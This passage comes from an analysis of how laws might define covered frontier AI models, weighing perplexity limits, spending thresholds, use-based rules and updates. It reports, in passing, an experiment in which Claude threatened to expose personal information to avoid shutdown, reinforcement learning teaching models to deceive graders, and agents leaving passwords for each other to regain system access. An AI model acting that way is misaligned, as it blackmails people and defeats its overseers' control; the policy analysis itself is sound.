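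The figures cover 13 models. OpenAI tested them all on the same data from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki singles out would take five or six months at the newer rate, compared with about three years at the older one.

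Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers would then set the next limit and the next milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the full passage, in which Pachocki also predicts that current auditing methods will get worse and that models will more often recognise when they are being tested. Both predictions are reasons to want a measure that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour in a test.

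OpenAI has proposed this as an industry standard. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) observes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks. But a legislature could use the same number as a trigger, and it would have some advantages over compute. Better algorithms and better data lower the loss, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by training more efficiently. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers the measure to compute for roughly this reason. A developer can also track the loss during training and stop before the limit, which it can't do with a test of the finished product. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the measure has also outlasted many benchmarks.

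### Comparing and gaming the numbers

A limit shared by several companies needs numbers that mean the same thing at each of them, and these don't yet. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one model divides the passage into 760 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit.

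Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but only if the models are tested on the same text. Each company currently tests on its own private code. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text, though it would need access to each developer's models before their later training.

Even OpenAI's own series may be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Broader capability indices also don't show the sudden acceleration of 2026. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which a score for single predictions wouldn't capture. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that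 this is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

A developer could also make its model's loss look worse on purpose. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite however capable it is, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A subtler trick would be to mix nonsense into the predictions so that every correct token gets 90 percent of the probability the model would otherwise give it. This adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss, raising a loss of 0.70 to about 0.81. The developer could filter out the nonsense whenever it used the model.

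### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it comes from the first stage of training and does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming.

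Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, collects the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
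| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | " | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | " | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. o3 scores another 6.5 points higher with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a legal threshold, because a law that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, which scores 12 points higher. The index belongs to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can recalculate it in full. But it would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4.5 to be more capable than o3, and OpenAI's own curve also suggests that loss is a poor guide to capability. Mowshowitz points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

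If a limit keeps developers from improving pretraining, they will put more into reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can teach the model to deceive the grader when that is easier than doing the task. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

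Pachocki's essay leaves some room for these objections. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and the proposed limits include "other measurements", so the dispute is mostly about what those other measurements should be. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures describe the danger better, but each requires tests, which bring back the problems of effort and incentive that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

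### How much a perplexity limit would leave out

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve a great deal at a fixed loss. Ivanov tried to measure how fast, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well the original pretrained version of each model predicted text written after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. A linear formula based on the pretrained version's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90 percent of the variation in the finished models' ECI scores.

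At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 percent

of the pace of progress would have continued with no improvement in perplexity at all. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 to 75 percent. It made little difference whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material, which weakens the complaint that OpenAI's curve depends on its choice of code.

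If these results carry over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov doesn't assume that they do. Open-weight developers may have gained from copying the answers of stronger closed models, which the companies that build those models can't do. Nobody in the sample faced a limit. With pretraining closed off, developers would move money and staff to the later stages, where progress might speed up or run into diminishing returns. The study also doesn't account for the possibility that companies inflate their perplexity.

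The result means that a legal threshold based on perplexity also goes out of date. A model just outside the limit would gain nearly seven points a year without getting any closer to it. Half the pace may still be useful to a government that wants to slow development, but it is a poor result for one that wants to know which models are dangerous.

### AI research by AI as a legal category

Some legislators want to regulate recursive self-improvement above all other capabilities. This is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, with little or no human involvement. If it speeds up progress, a model could be several generations old by the time a regulator has classified it. Kaplan wants measures of capability mainly to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

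AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The existing definition in SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and property damage, whereas self-improvement is a way of doing research and may harm nobody directly. The bill also requires a risk assessment before internal use, so a developer would have to consider whether a new model could take over its research before letting its own researchers use the model.

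Lorica doubts that anyone can draw the line. Does it count if a programmer uses a coding agent to improve the software that trains models? What if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best result? Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes one bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. The distinction is sound in principle, but a system that makes a training program faster does both, because it improves one piece of software and speeds up every later experiment.

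Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads METR's recent evidence as showing that extra labour from AI has roughly doubled the speed of AI research. A rule against any AI contribution to this research would therefore prohibit the way companies now write software.

The danger lies in the strength of the feedback. Suppose, as a simplification, that each point of capability speeds up research enough to produce r further points that would not otherwise have come. One initial point then leads to a total of

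1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the gain doubles. If it is 0.9, the gain is tenfold, and at 1 or above the sum has no limit. Ordinary coding help and runaway self-improvement are then the same activity with different values of r. Nobody can read r from a company's records, and it can change. Davidson thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it down, and regards an intelligence explosion as "far from inevitable".

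A legislator can avoid measuring the feedback by restricting which models may do research, and when. SB 27, a second California bill, would bar the largest developers from using a new frontier model to automate their AI research for a set period after they last changed its weights. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which supports the bill, explains that during this period the developer could train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use its output to "materially improve" the developer's designs or training methods. A regulator could then check dates in the company's logs instead of having to assess self-improvement. Someone would still have to decide what "materially" means, and Lifland and colleagues find the definition somewhat vague. They are more worried that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt.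 Model B, trained with 10^24 FLOP, could start running its developer's experiments on the day it was finished.

How much the vagueness matters depends on what the law requires. Under a ban, a company needs to know whether its programmers may use a coding agent. If the company only has to assess and report, a broad definition does far less harm, because including an ordinary coding assistant only adds an unnecessary page to its report. A category this unclear is a much better basis for AB 1's risk assessment than for a prohibition.

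### Models A, B and C again

A good capability test would cover both A, the large public model, and B, the small model distilled from it. It would clearly handle B better than the American compute thresholds do. But someone has to run the test, and if the law uses compute to decide who must test, B's developer has no duty to do so. In the EU, the Commission could designate B based on its benchmark results or number of users, if it learned of the model in time.

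C, the mid-sized model that reasons for a long time, would pass or fail depending on how the testers ran it. It would seem unremarkable if they let it write only short answers, but the same weights might reach A's level with hours of reasoning and many attempts.

A perplexity limit set to cover A would probably miss B and C. B learned to reproduce A's answers, which may not make it nearly as good as A at predicting arbitrary text. C is like o1 and o3, which had almost the same loss as a much weaker model.

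## The developer or the use as the test

Compute, test scores and perplexity are properties of a model. A law can also apply to the company that builds the model (entity-based regulation) or to how someone uses it (use-based regulation). Neither approach requires a regulator to reconstruct a training run or guess how hard the testers tried.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier law should cover large AI developers, whatever models they build. They begin with an example of how compute thresholds fail. In September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. In programming and mathematics, o1-mini outperformed many frontier models, but the bill would almost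 certainly have missed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is getting harder to count and that nobody has found a better proxy among models' other properties.

They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so a rule about companies needs fewer updates. The record since 2025 mostly supports this. Six of the seven companies on Sexton's May 2026 list of frontier developers already appear in Bommasani and colleagues' report of June 2025, and all six have since replaced their leading models. But new developers do appear, such as xAI, which was founded in 2023 and released the first model above 10^26 FLOP less than two years later. The companies' finances also change quickly, and forecasters underestimated both OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A legal trigger set in dollars may therefore need updating even while the list of companies stays fairly stable.

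Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models, or an unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a rule about how a company handles its models would not address either failure. They also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. The two might be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel pose a similar problem, because a law based on each model's training compute may not cover any of them.

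Ball and Ramakrishnan finally compare AI developers with companies in other industries. American law regulates drugs product by product. A drug takes years to develop, and after a batch leaves the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it more dangerous. A bank offers its services continuously, so a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model constantly faces new kinds of attack and its safety depends on the company continuing to monitor it.

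This comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well for an open-weight model, which leaves the developer's control much as a pill leaves its manufacturer's. Every American bank, however small, also needs a charter and has a supervisor, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A size test for AI developers, with no rules for smaller companies, copies only the extra scrutiny of large banks.

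Regulating the company avoids one problem of definition, since a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much fine-tuning makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also suggests regulating developers or families of models, because many models are closely related and separate requirements for each would be redundant.

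### Three ways to write the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or better. A bank's spending on fraud detection would not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration and mention alternatives, such as counting only spending on compute.

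California combined a company test with a compute test. In early July 2025, the draft of SB 53 used only compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. In its analysis of the later text, the committee attributes this and several other changes to concerns from the bill's opponents. Frontier developers with revenue below the threshold still had a shorter list of duties.

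Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, uses a lower compute threshold and two alternative tests of size.

| Trigger | Condition about the model | Condition about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion spent on AI research last year, or planned for this year |
| SB 53, stricter duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | *And* more than $500 million in gross revenue last year, counting affiliates |
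| Anthropic | More than 10^25 FLOP | *And* either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

Anthropic's compute condition alone would cover fairly modest developers, since even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, exceeds it. The money conditions therefore exclude more developers than the compute condition does.

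The duties in Anthropic's proposal go beyond individual models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. A covered developer would need a security programme that protects against insiders and would have to test how well it guards its algorithmic secrets. Every six months, it would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a capability threshold, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

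### Cases B, D and E

Three of the imaginary models, B, D and E, show where these triggers differ. B is a small model distilled from A, the large public one. D is as strong as A, but only its developer's staff use it. E is also as strong as A, and its developer has billions in investment but no revenue. Suppose the developers of A, D and E each spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and D's developer also earns billions from other products.

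| Case | Ball and Ramakrishnan | SB 53, stricter duties | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, from a startup | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B, from the company that sells A | Covered | Company covered, but B is not a frontier model | Covered by the company's risk report |
| D | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| E | Covered | Not covered; lighter duties only | Covered |

E is the clearest argument for measuring spending. A company can train a frontier model for years before it sells anything, and it can pay for compliance with its investors' money. Under California's revenue test, D's developer would also escape the stricter duties if it had no other products, because it would have no revenue. Those duties include the one that matters most for a model nobody outside the company can see, which is to send the state summaries of the developer's assessments of risks from internal use.

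The same weights for B would be regulated under two of the three triggers if a giant company had developed them, but under none if a startup had.

### What is wrong with measuring the company

Bommasani and colleagues think that general tests of company size suit AI poorly. Their main example is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built hugely influential models. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a test based on total size could cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The spending clause deals with both the headcount problem and the problem of companies in other industries, because it counts only research on general-purpose AI. SB 53 deals with the second by also requiring a large training run. Neither solves the problem of a small company with a dangerous model.

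Falling costs will make that problem worse. If training a model with some dangerous ability costs $300 million today, and the cost falls tenfold a year, it will cost $3 million in two years. A threshold of $1 billion would then exclude almost everyone who could build such a model. So a company test needs less updating only if the law is meant for monitoring the leading developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede this. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, regulating the biggest companies will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's SB 53 briefly included a modest answer. Its July draft required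 the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that clause too.

A developer that spends $1.2 billion on research could also stay under a $1 billion threshold by dividing the spending equally among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, and banking regulators can treat companies under common control as one. They add that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Their argument is persuasive, but their sample clause has no rule for counting related companies together, so a legislature would have to add one, as California did by counting affiliates' revenue.

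Accounting is a harder problem than subsidiaries. The same chips can train a model at night and serve customers during the day, so a developer just above the $1 billion threshold could assign more of the chips' cost to customer service. It could also argue that some of its research was aimed at less than human-level ability. A public company's accounts may not separate AI research from other research, and a private company may not publish accounts at all.

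A developer's revenue also lags behind its models' capabilities. If a new company releases its first model in January 2026 and earns $2 billion that year, it doesn't count as a large developer under SB 53 until January 2027, when it may already have replaced the model several times. The spending clause avoids most of this delay by including planned spending, but an official would have to see the company's budget to apply it, and those plans can change.

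People disagree about whether size rules help or hurt incumbents. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that exempting small companies makes the industry less likely to become concentrated. An incumbent could complain that a rival such as E's developer gets the same capability without the same duties. But a threshold can also protect companies far above it. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, but 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Lighter duties for smaller developers, as in SB 53, make the increase in duties at the threshold less abrupt.

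### The case for regulating uses

A model hurts people only when it is used, for example when an employer rejects them unfairly, a clinic acts on a wrong diagnosis or a bank refuses them a loan because of a flawed score. Supporters of use-based regulation therefore want rules at that point, where the harm is concrete and a regulator often already exists. An agency that has supervised lending for decades knows what an unfair refusal looks like and which records to demand. Lorica takes this approach by default, preferring to govern AI applications through each industry's existing laws.

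This approach also leaves developers free to experiment with training any model they like, and customers can use it to write birthday poems without filling in forms. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on related grounds in his veto message, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He said the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

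Case F, the weak model that screens job applicants, is the best example of what rules based on use can do. It falls far below every compute threshold, would score low on any test of dangerous capabilities, and may come from a tiny developer. Every trigger based on the model or the company fails to cover it, but it can still treat thousands of people unfairly. A rule about hiring covers F because of what it does, and will still cover its successors when chips and algorithms have changed.

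### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. The first covers an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside conformity assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data and meets the legal definition of a medical device.

The second route is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas. These areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can add a use that poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks continuously, make it suitably accurate and robust, and state its accuracy in the instructions.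 F would come under this route once the postponed duties begin in December 2027.

The second route depends entirely on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the *provider* specifies. This is easy to apply to F, because the provider of an applicant-screening tool will describe it as one. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that can screen applicants and also plan a holiday. If only the provider's description counted, the provider could avoid the rules by not listing hiring as a use.

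The Commission tried to close this gap in draft guidelines of May 2026. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) concludes from the draft's more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the rules broadly.

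If a provider rules out hiring as a use of its chatbot and an employer screens applicants with it anyway, the employer legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider normally has to give the employer documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses. The employer, which knows least about the model, could then have to show on its own that the system is accurate and robust.

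### How far "decision" can stretch

Texas considered a broader rule in Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 1709. The bill defined a high-risk system as one that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A consequential decision was one that materially affected a consumer's access to any of 13 kinds of things, including jobs, loans, housing, transport and voting, or their cost or terms. A company that used such a system would have had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification.

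Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of a small business advertising a job on social media to show how far this could reach. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, and so who gets a chance to apply. The business has therefore arguably used AI in a consequential decision about employment, and might need an impact assessment just to post the advertisement. The same could be true if it asked a chatbot to help draft the job description.

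The text of the bill weakens this example. HB 1709 exempted small businesses as the federal government defines them. It also counted a factor as substantial only if someone considered it in making the decision, it was likely to change the outcome, and it weighed more than any other factor. A chatbot's help with a job description would rarely weigh that much. For a large employer, the result depends on which decision a court looks at, because the platform's algorithm plays no direct part in whom to hire but may be the only factor in who hears about the job.

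Other drafting problems in the bill support the broader complaint. It exempted calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Only systems that were such a factor counted as high-risk, so the exemption did nothing. The definition of "consumer" also excluded people acting in an employment context, so a court might have decided that job applicants had no protection. That would have defeated one of the bill's main purposes, along with the job-advertisement example.

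Texas legislators replaced HB 1709 with HB 149 in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* summarises the version that became law in June, which created an AI council and a programme for testing AI systems, and requires some disclosures to consumers.

Broad rules on use can also cost more than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, but millions of harmless uses that a law like HB 1709 might cover. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, predicts that most of the economic gains from AI will come from practical applications rather than AI development. If so, paperwork for users falls on the more valuable activity. This is an argument for a short, precise list of regulated uses, but the applicants whom F rejects still need some rule about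 hiring.

### What a list of uses cannot reach

Some dangers exist before anyone uses the model. A model may learn during training to deceive the people who test it, or a thief may copy its weights before release. Customers can't prevent either, and they usually can't detect the deception. Rules on use also do little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon. That is already a crime, and someone willing to commit it won't comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

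General-purpose agents are hard to cover with any list of high-risk uses, because users keep finding new tasks for them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and ordered live fish. Running a shop is not a high-risk use, and these losses were trivial.

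In another, more worrying experiment, Anthropic researchers gave Claude access to a simulated company's email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. When Claude learned that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. No legislator would put "promoting competitiveness" on a list of dangerous uses. The danger came from how the model pursued a harmless goal, and the same danger could arise in many other harmless jobs.

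Even where the list covers an agent, the duties may not suit it. Accuracy is easy to define for an image recognition system, because each answer is right or wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct.

### Using both kinds of rule

The simplest combination is to keep two sets of laws. Maldonado would limit frontier laws to catastrophic risks and leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws about how people use AI, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions. The laws could refer to each other where they overlap. Legislators then don't have to expand the definition of a frontier model to include F, or address biological weapons in a hiring law.

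The frontier law can contain several triggers. Bommasani and colleagues advise matching each trigger to its purpose: headcount or revenue to protect startups, test results to prevent misuse, and measures of impact for harm from widespread use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests several thresholds, any of which would be enough, with one for general capability and others for particular risks. Suppose a law covered every company that met Anthropic's conditions, or any model that officials found to have a listed dangerous ability. The first trigger would cover A, D and E, as well as C, the mid-sized model that reasons for a long time, if C's developer was large enough. The second could cover B even if a startup made it, but only if somebody tested it. A separate hiring law would cover F.

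Many products would come under both laws, so legislators would also have to divide the work. If an employer screens applicants with a tool built on A, only A's developer can examine how the model behaves during training, and it can fix some faults for every customer at once. But the developer can't see whether the tool rejects more women than men among the employer's applicants, which only the employer can check. Lorica asks how anyone will tell, after something goes wrong, whether the model or the company using it was at fault. The answer will often depend on information that the developer holds. A cross-reference between the two laws could require the developer to give its test results and known failure modes to any customer with a listed use, even one whose contract forbids that use. Developers would object to helping customers who break their terms, but the applicants had no part in that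 contract.

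## New versions, modified models and models used only inside the company

A law must specify when its duties begin, as well as which models, companies or uses it covers. A developer spends months building a frontier model and may use it internally long before releasing it, and some models are never released. Developers also keep changing their models after release.

### Four moments at which duties can begin

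| Moment | What the developer knows | Rules that start here |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The planned compute and security, but not what the model will be able to do | EU notification; California's definition of a frontier developer |
| End of training | Test results | None in the main laws |
| First internal use | Test results, and soon how the model behaves in real work | SB 53's rules on internal use; the risk assessment proposed in AB 1 |
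| Public release | All of this, but not yet what customers will do with the model | Most EU duties; SB 53's transparency report |

Of the duties now in force, the EU's applies earliest in a model's development. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider should estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts and give notice then if the estimate is above the threshold. For legal purposes, the model's lifecycle also begins with that run, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks from then on.

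But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The two provisions work together well enough for a model that its developer plans to sell, but poorly for one it plans to use only internally.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also covers companies early in a model's development, but it requires little of them at that stage. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before such a run, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 dropped them. SB 53's transparency report is due only when the developer releases the model.

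Classifying a model at the end of training would let testers examine the weights before anyone relies on them, but training often has no clear end. A developer may release one copy of the weights and continue reinforcement learning on another. If a duty began at the end of training, the developer could delay it by planning another round.

It is also hard to say when internal use begins. During reinforcement learning, a model may run programs and search for files on real computers before any employee gives it real work. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define "extensively".

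Release is the easiest moment to observe, though it can be partial. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, but not to the general public, so that they could fix flaws in important software. That probably counts as a release under California's SB 53, which covers making a model available to any third party for use. The law makes an exception for third parties whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer has some reason to describe its first customers as testers.

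### When a modified model counts as a new one

Many companies start from someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that this rule applies only to downstream companies and that their duties are limited to the modification.

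SB 1047's final text instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuned models. The computing power used for fine-tuning counts towards a model's total, but on the most natural reading a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 50 trillion tokens using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The startup fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of legal documents, which takes

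6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

or 0.004 percent of the original total.

| Rule | Compute at which the startup would answer for a new model | Text it would have to train on |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 17 trillion tokens |
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12.5 trillion tokens |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 42 trillion tokens |

The startup would need over 6,000 times as much text to reach even the lowest of these thresholds. That is sensible for a legal research tool, but another startup could use the same small amount of compute to train the model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks, and these rules would treat both startups the same way. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper, points out that few of today's modifications are likely to reach the EU threshold, although a little fine-tuning can still change what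 an open-weight model can do.

The EU threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so it is higher for models that took more compute to train. A company can use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a model that took 10^27 FLOP without crossing the threshold, and that is more than enough to train a frontier model from scratch. The limit is stricter for a company that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

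SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for smaller modifications to its model. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers of open-weight models objected that they can't foresee what strangers will do with downloaded weights. They can't predict what any particular stranger will do, but they can test, before publishing the weights, how much fine-tuning it takes to bring out a dangerous ability.

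### Frequent updates, combined models and learning after release

The EU's guidelines treat a model as the same one after any change its original developer makes following the main pretraining run, whether before or after release. Officials therefore don't have to decide which updates matter, and a developer can't escape its duties by renaming the product. But products with very different capabilities can then count as one model. If GPT-4o and o1 came from the same pretraining run, as their nearly equal loss suggests, they would be one model under the guidelines, even though o1 is much more capable.

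California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Small updates can add up. If each of twenty updates raises a model's success rate on some dangerous task by 2 percent, no single update looks important, but the final rate is 1.02^20 ≈ 1.49 times the original. A developer could catch this cumulative change by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, rather than with the previous version.

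A model's version number is a poor guide to its risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose name suggests a minor update. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards required at that level.

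An agent that combines several models is harder to classify. Suppose one model plans, a second writes code and a third checks it, and each took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but the models only exchange text and keep separate weights, so none of them passes the American threshold. The EU would presume systemic risk for each model, but it has no corresponding threshold for the combination, which it treats as an AI system. If the company replaces the planner with a better one, the agent may become much more capable without anyone training or modifying a model.

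The rules are easier to apply to a model that learns after release if its provider changes the weights. The guidelines tell providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10^22 every night, the model reaches the EU threshold after 100 nights, and the provider should notify the Commission. But if every customer has a private copy that learns from its own work, each copy adds very little compute, and none would count as new even if it behaved very differently after a year.

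Agents can also pass on what they have learned without any change to the weights. In the incident at OpenAI described below, agents in separate test runs left each other notes, tools and passwords, and agents built on a second internal model later used some of this material to regain access to a system. Under a law that identifies new versions by new training, none of this would count as a new version.

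### Case D under the current rules

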